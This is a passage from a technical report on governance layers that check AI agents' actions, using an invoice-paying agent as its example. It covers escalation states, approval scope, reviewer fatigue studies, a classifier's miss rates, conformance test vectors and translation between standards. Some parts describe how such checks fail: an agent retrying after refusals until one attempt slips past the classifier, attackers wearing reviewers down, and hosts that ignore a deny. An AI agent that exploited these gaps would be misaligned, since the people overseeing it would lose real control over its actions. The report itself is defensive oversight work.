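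Allowing an action and logging it also works only if the log survives the outage. ACGP suggests a local buffer of up to 1,000 events for recovering from storage failures. If each action produces three records and each record counts as an event, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour fills the buffer in 20 minutes.

ACS avoids part of this problem because its decision engine runs as a library inside the host and does not depend on a remote steward. Its classifiers and approval services can still be remote. Microsoft designed ACS to fail closed when policy, evidence or verdict processing fails, so an outage at a fraud classifier could stop every payment whose policy uses it. ACS's contract is easier to audit than ACGP's list of fallbacks, but it gives a company less freedom to keep harmless work running.

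Refusal is also not always the safe choice. If the agent discovers that a scheduled payment is fraudulent and tries to cancel it, a layer that fails closed will stop the cancellation and the money will go out. A company should therefore choose the fallback for each kind of action, where its software allows this:

| Action | If the checks cannot finish |
|---|---|
| Pay a new supplier | Hold the payment for a person |
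| Pay a known supplier a small, regular amount | Use the cached policy, with a limit on the total paid during the outage |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Refuse |
| Look up an invoice's due date | Allow and log |
| Cancel a scheduled payment | Allow and log, then alert the finance team |

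## Handing a decision to a person

When the layer escalates the $30,000 payment, the agent can carry on with other invoices, but this one has to wait, possibly for days. In that time the host may restart, the reviewer may go on holiday, and someone may edit the supplier's record. To handle these events, the layer must store the escalation as a request that is always in one defined state.

### The states of an escalation

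A request starts as pending and can leave that state only once.

| Change of state | Who may make it | What the agent may do | What must survive a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to pending | The layer | Work on other invoices, but not propose this payment again | The whole proposed action, the reason and the deadline |
| Pending to approved | A reviewer with authority over payments | Continue; the host makes the payment | What the approval covers and whether the host has used it |
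| Pending to changed | The same reviewer | Wait while the layer checks the new version | Both versions and who made the change |
| Pending to refused | The same reviewer | Continue with other work | The refusal and how far it extends |
| Pending to expired | The host, at the deadline | Whatever the timeout rule allows | The fact that nobody answered |

The agent can't make any of these changes itself. The host should store the deadline as a date and time, because a countdown that starts again after each restart might never end.

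If a reviewer changes a payment, it goes back through the checks, since the reviewer can mistype an amount. If only the rule that triggered the review flags it again, the reviewer's edit is final, because the payment would otherwise return to the same reviewer forever. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for building agents, uses "user confirmation" for a plain yes or no and "return of control" to let a person alter the parameters or add context.

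A refusal should also specify how much it rules out. If finance rejects a payment because the date is wrong, the agent can correct it and try again, but if the supplier is fake, the agent must not look for another way to pay. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In the sample log from Cheng and colleagues, the approver is the "initiator", the person who started the task. That suits a draft email, but an insider who created the fake supplier could start the payment task and then approve the payment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output oversee it.

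If the host crashes after sending an approved payment but before storing the result, the approval will look unused on restart, and the host may pay again. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and return the first result. The host should create and store this key before it pays.

### When nobody answers

| Result at the deadline | Effect on the payment | Weakness |
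|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It does not go out; the agent may propose it again | Genuine suppliers get paid late |
| Ask another reviewer | It waits for a new deadline | The substitute may know less, and the chain has to end somewhere |
| Keep waiting | It stays pending | Requests pile up and their facts go out of date |
| Allow | It goes out | A fraudster only has to submit the invoice when nobody is at work |
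| Halt the run | It does not go out, and neither does anything else | One absent reviewer stops forty invoices |

ACGP applies a "timeout fallback" to unanswered escalations in active mode, so a buyer needs to know which of these results the product uses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a set time limit and a route for when the main reviewer is unavailable. The request for the $30,000 invoice could go to a second reviewer after one working day and be refused after two if nobody has answered. Counting only working time matters because a four-hour limit that starts at five on a Friday will otherwise expire before anyone reads the request.

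Allowing an action by default can make sense if it is harmless and reversible, such as sending a reminder to a colleague. But when an action goes ahead unless someone objects, the company has only given notice of it and shouldn't count silence as human approval.

A reviewer may click "approve" a second after the deadline. The host should reject the late approval and open a new request with current facts, because the agent may already have acted on the expiry.

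### What an approval covers

Suppose the head of finance approves the $30,000 payment, and the same supplier sends a $28,000 invoice the next day.

| Scope of the approval | What happens to the second invoice |
|---|---|
| This call with these arguments | It waits for its own review |
| This kind of call | The agent pays it |
| This run | The agent pays it if the run is still going |
| Until revoked | The agent pays it, and any later one |

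The last two scopes say how long the approval lasts but leave open what it covers. A definition needs both.

The head of finance may have checked only that the invoice matched a purchase order. If the layer stores this as `supplier S-2041: approved`, it records a judgement about the supplier that nobody made. The second fraudulent invoice then goes through without review.

Automatic checks make the same mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a classifier decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but had not mentioned overwriting the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action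 earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Users also accumulate broad approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python command, so in practice they allow almost anything. People often grant such permissions to stop the prompts, so Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

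*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, describes a company that checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then approve payments without setting off an alert. The guidance warns about stale "allow" decisions and recommends explicit expiry times when agents delegate authority.

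For the invoice, a narrow approval could look like this:

```
approval:
  action: pay_invoice
  invoice: INV-1187
  supplier: S-2041
  account_ending: 4471
  amount: 30000
  currency: USD
  uses: 1
  expires: 2026-10-09T17:00Z
```

Just before paying, the host compares every field with the payment it is about to make.

### Edits after approval

Suppose the agent rereads the invoice after the approval, notices sales tax and raises the amount to $31,500. The new amount doesn't match the approved one, so the host opens a new request. If the layer had stored only `INV-1187: approved`, the approval would cover a payment of any amount, including this one.

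It is less clear whether a lower amount needs a new approval. A credit note might reduce the payment to $28,000, and few reviewers would want to check it again. The company can write the approval as "up to $30,000", as long as it still covers only one payment. Otherwise, the agent could spend the remaining $2,000 separately.

A change to the supplier's bank account is easier to miss. The payment tool in the running example takes a supplier number, an amount and a currency, and the payment service looks up the account. If someone replaces the account after the approval, the tool's arguments stay the same but the money goes elsewhere. The approval therefore has to include the account the reviewer saw, and the host has to look up the account again before paying.

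Coding agents have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Someone could rewrite the script after the approval without changing the command.

### How people answer approval requests

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the commands are harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

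A controlled test gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

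The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than a finance manager would with the company's money. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic mode the default. And Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have clicked faster from the start.

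Yan (2026) found that people outside the software industry were more cautious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions.

| How the group controlled the agent | People | Prompts per person | Time per person | Excess actions blocked |
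|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a prompt for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Answered prompts chosen by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The first group spent about eight seconds on each action. In the second group, the model escalated all seven excess actions, but the participants approved 46% of them.

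Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the agent acted, and participants then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. The difference between this group and the first remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not. Yan also assigned all later recruits to the standing-rules group, which weakens the comparison. Participants had nothing real at stake, and some approvals were reasonable. For example, one excess action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

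People's own accounts are more flattering than the results of these tests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

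Human review can fail because the prompt is poor as well as because the person is inattentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain the effect of the command. AWS likewise warns against showing reviewers a proposed action without its data sources or consequences. For the invoice, the request should show when the supplier entered the database, who added it, the bank account and what the approval will cover. The host should fill in these facts from its own records.

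### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automatic decisions. Reading files and editing inside the project folder need no check. Other actions go to a classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't justify its actions to the classifier, and hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly.

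The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| Anthropic's test cases | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Misses it | 6.6% | 17% |
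| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses it | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did, though those commands were chosen to be obvious. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, where auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

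Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses which mode. In a separate test of malicious instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode. But even without permission checks, the latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

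When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions. The limit of three matters more for an agent that keeps trying, because a single refusal doesn't reliably stop it. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the actual figure should be lower.

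When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it has nobody to ask, so it ends the process. An accounts-payable agent that starts whenever an invoice arrives also runs without a user interface, so it needs a queue of stored requests that a reviewer can open later.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

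### Fewer escalations or mandatory ones

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because its reviewer stops paying attention. This result comes from modelling, not from a study of people, but the reasoning is simple. Suppose a filter sends on only a share *s* of the harmful actions. Selective escalation catches more than escalating everything when:

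```
s × (catch rate with few requests)  >  (catch rate with many requests)
```

With the 17% and 5% rates from Anthropic's testers, *s* only has to exceed 0.29, so a filter that missed two-thirds of the harmful actions would still do better. Those rates come from one artificial task, and a company should measure its own, but they show how quickly extra requests can defeat their purpose.

According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that deliberately wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a fraudster could send fifty small, genuine-looking invoices before the one they most want approved.

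The argument for mandatory escalation is that the filter misses some cases a person should review. A fixed rule that a person must approve every large payment to a new supplier is harder to mislead than a classifier, and it makes a named person responsible for each payment. If the rule applies three times a week, reviewer fatigue is a minor concern.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, leans towards mandatory review. It lists "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps" among its control points and tells organisations to make agents stop and escalate when uncertain. For high-stakes actions, it recommends both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises the part on operations as advising human checkpoints for high-impact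 actions where mistakes would have serious consequences.

A literal reading of the guidance would require approval for every "decision-making step", including each $40 payment, and people would again get too many prompts. The guidance is more workable if its distinction between moderate and high stakes determines who must approve. It also limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a company that followed it strictly would probably not let an agent pay a new supplier $30,000.

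The accounts-payable team can act on both cases by making review mandatory for a short list of actions, such as large payments to new suppliers and changes to bank details, and using scores to choose a limited number of others. If a new rule creates more work than reviewers can handle, the team should remove another from the list.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used for hiring and credit scoring. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably outside this category, but one that screens job applicants could fall within it.

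The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page does not require a person to approve each action. It requires a design that people can effectively oversee, with measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
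- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

The requirement that two people separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. An approval queue by itself meets only part of this list, because it does not let the reviewer stop a running agent or reverse a payment. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

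"Effective" oversight is harder to identify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that clear standards are still lacking. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The tester study is consistent with this argument, since reviewers did worse as the number of prompts grew, and training them would not change that number.

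A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests. The finance team could occasionally add a fake invoice to the approval queue, with the host set to refuse payment whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve 4 of 20 fake invoices, their catch rate is roughly 80%, and the company can use that figure to calculate which payments are worth reviewing. It can also compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift, and rotate reviewers or send them fewer requests if the rate falls.

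## Testing whether two implementations mean the same thing

A fake invoice can test the governance layer as well as its reviewers. Suppose the company is considering another vendor's layer that reads the same policy file. In a demonstration, both products return `escalate` for the $30,000 payment. They could still return different decisions when the supplier's age is missing, or one host could receive `escalate` and pay anyway.

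### A test in five steps

1. **Fix the inputs.** Give both products the same action, policy version, host data, agent history, risk tier, mode and time.
2. **Fix the scores.** If a language model or another classifier supplies a score, record its output once and feed the recording to both products.
3. **Run shared test vectors.** A test vector is a fixed input with its required output.
4. **Compare the interventions.**
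5. **Compare the effects.** Connect each host to a fake payment service and count the payments it receives.

The current time is a test input that is easy to forget. A supplier who is 29 days old in one run may be 30 days old in the next, and the new-supplier tripwire then stops firing. *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) describes a protocol in which a host asks a separate program, the verifier, to allow or deny an action. The host sends the current time with each request, and the verifier must judge expiry by that time instead of its own clock. A tester can therefore repeat a case exactly by sending the same time again.

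For the accounts-payable agent, with a fixed risk score of 0.05 and enforcing mode on, a small set of vectors could be:

| Case | Required intervention | Payments the fake service should receive |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 to a supplier added yesterday | `escalate` | None until a reviewer approves, then one |
| The same payment, and the reviewer refuses it | `escalate` | None |
| The same payment, with the supplier's age missing | `escalate` | None until a reviewer approves, then one |
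| $30,000 to a supplier added six years ago | `ok` | One |
| The first case, with the tripwire deleted from the policy | `ok` | One |

The last case checks whether the first case really tests the tripwire. If the payment still waits after someone deletes the tripwire, something else was holding it, and the first case is not evidence that the tripwire works. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) proposes a method for testing audit records and requires a check like this for every kind of defect that a verifier must reject.

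Mih also reports, without giving figures, a run in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of a shared set of test vectors. Part of the disagreement came from a condition that neither side had written down. In a related example, two programs compute the same fingerprint of a record only if the record has none of three features, one of which is a decimal number. A test suite that used only whole-dollar amounts would miss the decimal problem, and the programs would then produce different fingerprints for an invoice of $30,000.50. The draft concerns records, not interventions, but test vectors for a governance layer can have the same gap.

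### What ACGP's consistency rule covers

ACGP requires two conforming products to return the same intervention if they receive the same trace, blueprint and outputs from deterministic scorers, such as fixed rules and database lookups. For scorers based on language models, a product must record the model, its version, the seed or temperature and the raw output, so that people can explain any differences. The test vectors supply fixed scores, so the test does not involve the models.

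This is a reasonable way to test the rules, but it leaves out the scoring, the part most likely to differ between vendors. If two products intervene differently, a tester can feed one product's recorded scores into the other. If the interventions then match, the difference came from the scoring.

The rule also omits the agent's history. If one copy of the agent has a trust debt of 8 and another has none, the same harmless lookup gets `escalate` for the first and `ok` for the second, even though the trace, blueprint and scores are identical. ACGP's printed trust-debt test vector avoids this problem by stating the starting debt. A company that compares products on live traffic has to make sure the starting debts match.

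A vendor can claim conformance only if its product passes every vector in the Standard suite. The vendor must also publish the suite version, the date and any known deviations, but the listed conditions do not include a test by an outsider. ACGP (2026), the January draft of the conformance rules, was looser. Its sample test of whether two products work together checks only that the second product's answer is one of six permitted words, not that it is the right one, so a product that blocked every action would pass.

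### A test vector with the wrong answer

ACGP's conformance document prints a vector called `ctq-001`, which tests the weighted average of the five quality scores:

```
reasoning quality     0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125
knowledge grounding   0.88 × 0.20 = 0.1760
ethical alignment     0.90 × 0.20 = 0.1800
tool safety           0.92 × 0.20 = 0.1840
context awareness     0.89 × 0.15 = 0.1335
                            total = 0.8860
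```

The vector requires 0.8825. The difference of 0.0035 is 35 times the permitted tolerance of 0.0001. The required risk score is wrong by the same amount, at 0.1175 instead of 0.1140.

The January draft has the same inputs and the same wrong answer, so rewriting the document did not fix the error. The version of 12 March still contains it, and no published correction has turned up. A test program would load its vectors from separate files in the project's repository. The examples listed there include `ctq-arithmetic-001.json`, which may contain a corrected version. A vendor should check that file before relying on the printed vector.

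One possible cause is a change of weights. Weights of 0.30 for reasoning quality and 0.15 for tool safety, both within ACGP's permitted ranges, give a total of exactly 0.8825. But software can't satisfy the suite by adopting them, because they give 0.9081 for another printed vector, the one with the missing grounding score, where the suite requires 0.9088.

A product that follows the formula therefore fails the printed vector, and could pass only by getting the formula wrong or having the answer built in. Under ACGP's rule for such conflicts, the document responsible for a subject takes precedence, and the document that contains the formula is responsible for evaluation. The conformance document also states that it does not define the protocol's semantics. So 0.8860 is correct, but a vendor still needs a perfect result to claim conformance.

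Engineers often treat tests as the most precise statement of what a specification means, because a number is harder to misread than a paragraph. That works only if someone produced the number by applying the rules. Mih accepts an expected result only if it comes from running the defined procedure. Running the formula once would have exposed the error in `ctq-001`.

A test that compared only interventions would have missed this difference, because risk scores of 0.1140 and 0.1175 lead to the same decision in every tier under the default thresholds. A test should also compare intermediate values, since an error that doesn't change the decision in one case may push the score across a threshold in another.

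A vector can also be correct and test too little. Under the January draft, a tripwire's severity decided the intervention, and a critical tripwire on a tier-3 agent had to halt it. Now only the tripwire's own `decision` counts. The new vector is supposed to show this, but its tripwire is critical, its agent is in tier 3 and its decision is `halt`. The old rule and the new one both give `halt`, so outdated software passes. Changing the decision to `escalate` would separate them:

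| Tripwire in the vector | January rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, `decision: halt` | `halt` | `halt` |
| Critical, `decision: escalate` | `halt` | `escalate` |

### ACS fixtures across programming languages

Microsoft has a similar set of fixed cases for ACS, which check that the .NET and Rust libraries return identical verdicts for the same snapshots. Microsoft also runs its introductory email example on a Python host and a Node host with the same manifest, and both get `deny`.

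These tests are based on the guarantee that the same manifest, snapshot, mode and classifier outputs always produce the same verdict. As in ACGP, the classifier outputs count as inputs, so the tests do not assess classifier quality.

The libraries agree partly because, according to *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, each one is a thin layer over the same decision-making core, written in Rust. The fixtures can catch an error in that layer, such as the Node library turning a missing supplier age into a zero. They can't show that two teams who read the specification separately would build the same thing, because only one team has built it. If that team misread a rule when writing the core, all the libraries will return the same wrong verdict.

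A shared core is still a good engineering choice. A company that uses ACS in both Python and .NET wants the two to match, and sharing code is the surest way to achieve that. The shared core becomes a weakness when another vendor writes its own version. Microsoft says that the specification is the source of truth and that any library behaviour that departs from it is a bug, but with only one core it is hard to tell which behaviour is required and which the code just happens to have. For the toolkit's other policy engine, Microsoft marks required behaviour separately from the defaults of its own implementation, so a second vendor at least knows what it has to copy.

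### Whether the host obeyed

A host that queries ACS about the $30,000 payment, logs `deny` and pays the invoice anyway would not fail any fixture, because the fixtures end when ACS returns its verdict. ACGP's suite goes a little further because it must include vectors for enforcing mode, such as one showing that an action waiting for approval is stored durably. But the vectors printed in the conformance document compare values such as scores and decisions, and none includes a tool that could show whether the action ran.

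Kondoju's draft puts more of the burden on the host. It defines what a host must do with each kind of bad answer and describes a test suite for hosts in any language. Adapted to the payment, with a fake service counting the requests, the cases could be:

| What the host receives | Payments the fake service should receive |
|---|---|
| `deny` | None |
| No answer within ten seconds | None |
| `allow`, but the verifier exits with an error | None |
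| An `allow` followed by a second verdict | None |
| An unknown word, such as `permit` | None |
| A valid `allow` | One |

The fourth case catches programs that take the common shortcut of reading only the first answer. The last case is needed because a host that never paid anything would pass the other five.

Writing hosts also improved the draft. In its first version, hosts had to treat an unrecognised denial code as a denial. Kondoju found that this could mean either passing the unknown code on as a genuine decision or discarding it and refusing the payment on the host's own account. The second version requires the host to discard it. The payment fails either way, but the log would have attributed the failure to the policy under the first reading and to a faulty verifier under the second. Kondoju works for Bolyra, which supplies components for the protocol. The protocol has no `escalate`,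 so it would cover only part of the accounts-payable policy.

The comparison should also cover timing. *EP Enforcement Point* (2026), another draft, requires a refusal to take effect before the host changes any state that carries an approval. A test of a refused payment should therefore check for side effects, such as an approval that the host has marked as used.

If the host sends the payment and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the host's log doesn't show whether the money moved. Wang (2026), in *Correctover Conformance Shape (CCS)*, separates three verdicts from four execution states, including "confirmed", "dispatched" and "indeterminate". A test report needs a similar third value, because counting an indeterminate payment as blocked would make the product look better than it is.

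### Translating between ACGP and ACS

Two products with different vocabularies can't share vectors until someone writes down which words correspond. Suppose the company uses ACGP for its policies and an ACS host for enforcement, so that a small program has to translate each decision:

| ACGP decision | Nearest ACS verdict | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| `ok` plus the flag | `warn` | The addition to trust debt |
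| `nudge` with a later payment date | `transform` | The agent's acknowledgement; the host simply applies the date |
| `escalate` | `escalate` | Little, if the host has an approval service |
| `block` in active mode | `deny` | Little |
| `block` in passive mode | `warn` | The fact that the rules would have refused the payment |
| `halt` | `deny` | The end of the run; the agent goes on to the next invoice |

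The translation in the last row is the most dangerous. A tripwire meant to halt the agent for trying to pay a supplier on a fraud list instead refuses that payment and lets the agent try the next thirty invoices. The log shows a successful refusal, so the missing halt is easy to overlook. To preserve the halt, the translator has to send a reserved reason code of the kind described earlier.

Passive mode causes the opposite problem. Microsoft requires hosts to enforce `deny`, so translating an advisory `block` as `deny` would turn a trial into enforcement and hold up real payments.

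In the other direction, the losses are different:

| ACS verdict | Nearest ACGP decision | What the translation loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| `deny` before the payment | `block` | Its force, if the session is in passive mode |
| `deny` after the payment | None | `block` would record a refusal of a payment that has gone out |
| `deny` caused by a runtime error | `block` | The cause; 2 points of trust debt for an outage |
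| `warn` | `ok` plus the flag | A mark for review and 0.1 points that the policy never asked for |
| `transform` | `nudge` with changes | Its force in passive mode, where the agent may send the original |
| `allow` with the label `confidential` | `ok` | The label, which a later check on outgoing email needs |

When translation turns runtime errors into blocks, the small loss of information can have a larger effect. If a service outage makes the fraud classifier fail four times in quick succession, the translated record contains four blocks, which is enough to put the agent in restricted mode.

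An ACS verdict cannot be translated into a complete ACGP record. ACGP requires every evaluation to include the five quality scores and a risk score, and ACS has none of these, so the translator would have to invent them or send an incomplete record. Translating from ACGP to ACS is easier because an ACS verdict has an `evidence` field that could carry the scores, although the host is not required to read them.

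A quick test is to translate each decision into the other implementation's vocabulary and back. `escalate` returns unchanged, but `halt` becomes `deny` and comes back as `block`.

Mih's rules for such translations suit this case well. The mapping must be a finite list of pairs with a version number, so the translator never matches values by similar spelling. A value missing from the list must not count as a success, so the translator can't turn an unfamiliar decision into `allow`. The tests should cover every pair on the list and at least one value outside it.

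Implementations that share a name can still need a translation. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* describes a different "ACS", co-created by the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, whose verdicts are allow, deny and modify. A vendor that claims to support ACS could mean either standard. Microsoft's own toolkit also isn't uniform, because the tutorial *Policy Engine* includes both of the usual words for refusal in its list of possible decisions, which are allow, deny, audit and block.

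"AGP" may also refer to two different protocols. BIAN publishes an Agent Governance Protocol for banks, and openagp describes its *Conformance Test Suite* as the official test tool for an Agent Governance Protocol. Most of the checks openagp lists concern the form of messages: whether they fit the schema, whether the JSON is byte-for-byte identical and whether the signatures are valid. Two products could pass those checks and still treat the $30,000 payment differently.

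### Why block rates do not compare

Vendors and companies like to report how many actions their layer blocked, but that number depends heavily on the layer's settings. Under ACGP's default thresholds, an action with a risk of 0.42 gets `nudge` in the two lowest tiers, `escalate` in the next three and `block` in the highest.

Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 have a risk of 0.08, 60 have 0.22, 30 have 0.42 and 10 have 0.65. The same work produces these rates:

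| Tier | Decision at 0.42 | Blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-0 | `nudge` | 0% | 1% |
| GT-1 | `nudge` | 1% | 0% |
| GT-2 to GT-4 | `escalate` | 1% | 3% |
| GT-5 | `block` | 4% | 0% |

The actions and the scores are the same, so the second agent behaves no worse than the first and its layer works no better. A reader who saw only "0% blocked" and "4% blocked" might conclude otherwise.

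The count of actions is just as easy to change. If the agent retries each of 10 blocked payments four times and is blocked every time, 10 blocks in 1,000 actions become 50 in 1,040, and the rate rises from 1% to 4.8%. If the company instead starts to govern database lookups, and this adds 9,000 harmless actions to the original count, the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

ACGP requires conforming products to export their decision counts in a standard format. Its sample covers one hour and lists 1,200 `ok` decisions, 43 nudges, 7 escalations, 3 blocks and no halts, which gives a block rate of 0.24%. It also lists 18 flags, which overlap with the other decisions and don't belong in the total. The format has no field for the tier, the policy version or the mode, so two companies could exchange these files and still be unable to compare them. The three blocks in the sample, for example, may have been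 advice that the host ignored.

For a rate to mean the same thing in two reports, each report has to give:

- the kinds of action it counts, how many of each, and where in the loop the layer checked them
- the policy version, the risk tier, and the thresholds actually in force
- the scoring model and its version
- the mode, and how many blocked actions ran anyway
- whether a repeated attempt counts once or every time
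- how many blocks came from timeouts and other faults
- how many actions restricted mode changed to `escalate`

Even then, a block rate measures how strict a layer is. To compare how well two layers work, a company has to run both on the same set of actions, which people have labelled harmful or harmless, and report the share of harmful actions each layer stopped and the share of harmless ones it held up.

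### How much to standardise

Microsoft wants to standardise the interface: the points where the host consults the layer, the form of the input, the verdicts and the host's duty to carry them out. Each company still sets its own rules and can write them in an existing policy language. Microsoft argues that every agent framework has its own hooks, so a company that uses several has to rewrite the same policy for each, and its security team has no single place to inspect it. A standard interface solves that problem without requiring companies to agree on what counts as a risky payment.

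Kondoju would standardise even less. His protocol covers one question and one answer between two programs, and he argues that keeping it small makes it testable. The ACS interface is broader and leaves more to the host. For example, two hosts can both honour a `warn` even if one alerts the finance team and the other only writes to a log that nobody reads.

ACGP goes much further and fixes the five quality dimensions, the range of each weight, the default thresholds and the arithmetic of trust debt. The main benefit is a minimum standard, so a careless author can't give a high-risk agent looser score thresholds than its tier allows, and a customer who knows an agent's tier knows something about how its vendor governs it.

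ACGP leaves the scoring to vendors and explicitly excludes prompts, learned heuristics and calibration data, so the same action could score above 0.40 with one vendor and below it with another. To make the thresholds comparable, the project would also need a common set of scored examples, which each vendor could use to show that its 0.40 means roughly the same as the others'.

Others would let each organisation set its own thresholds, as Kaptein and colleagues do. The earlier cost calculation supports this approach. If one company needs very different thresholds for a large invoice and a small refund, a default for a whole industry will be wrong for most payments.

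ACGP's own history is another reason to wait. In January, a product could claim the conformance level meant for production only if it supported "governance contracts", which set time limits and fallbacks for each evaluation. The January draft justified this requirement as a way to prevent rival fast and standard versions of the protocol. By March, governance contracts were an optional preview outside the conformance tests, and the three conformance levels had become one. Such changes are normal for a young specification, but a company that had built its product around the January rules would have had to start again.

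The interface, the verdicts and the host's duties look ready to standardise, because testers can check them with a fake payment service and companies benefit from agreeing on them even when their policies differ. Default thresholds are more useful inside one company, which can require all its teams to use the same scorer.

### NIST and the IETF

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It had already published a request for information on securing agents and a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. Both invite comments and set no requirements, so a vendor cannot conform to them.

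The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several drafts on controlling or auditing agents:

| Draft | Date | What it would define | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EP Enforcement Point* | June 2026 | Duties of the program that enforces a decision | allow, allow with sign-off, deny |
| Mih | July 2026 | How to test audit records from several parties | None of its own |
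| Kondoju | August 2026 | The exchange between a host and a verifier | allow, deny |
| Wang | August 2026 | Checks on tool calls, with signed receipts | allow, deny, escalate |

All four are individual drafts. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author replaces it. The IETF says that readers should cite such a draft only as work in progress. Its record for Mih's draft shows no working group, no consensus and no place in the publication process.

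Publication would not necessarily make these drafts standards either. Mih and Kondoju aim for "informational" status and Wang for "experimental", and the IETF uses both labels for documents outside its standards track. Mih's draft also postpones important parts, including the format of its registries and the procedure for generating test vectors. A vendor that advertises "IETF-compliant agent governance" based on one of these drafts claims an endorsement the IETF has not given. A buyer can ask for the draft's exact name and version, and for the test results.

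## Auditing what an agent was permitted to do

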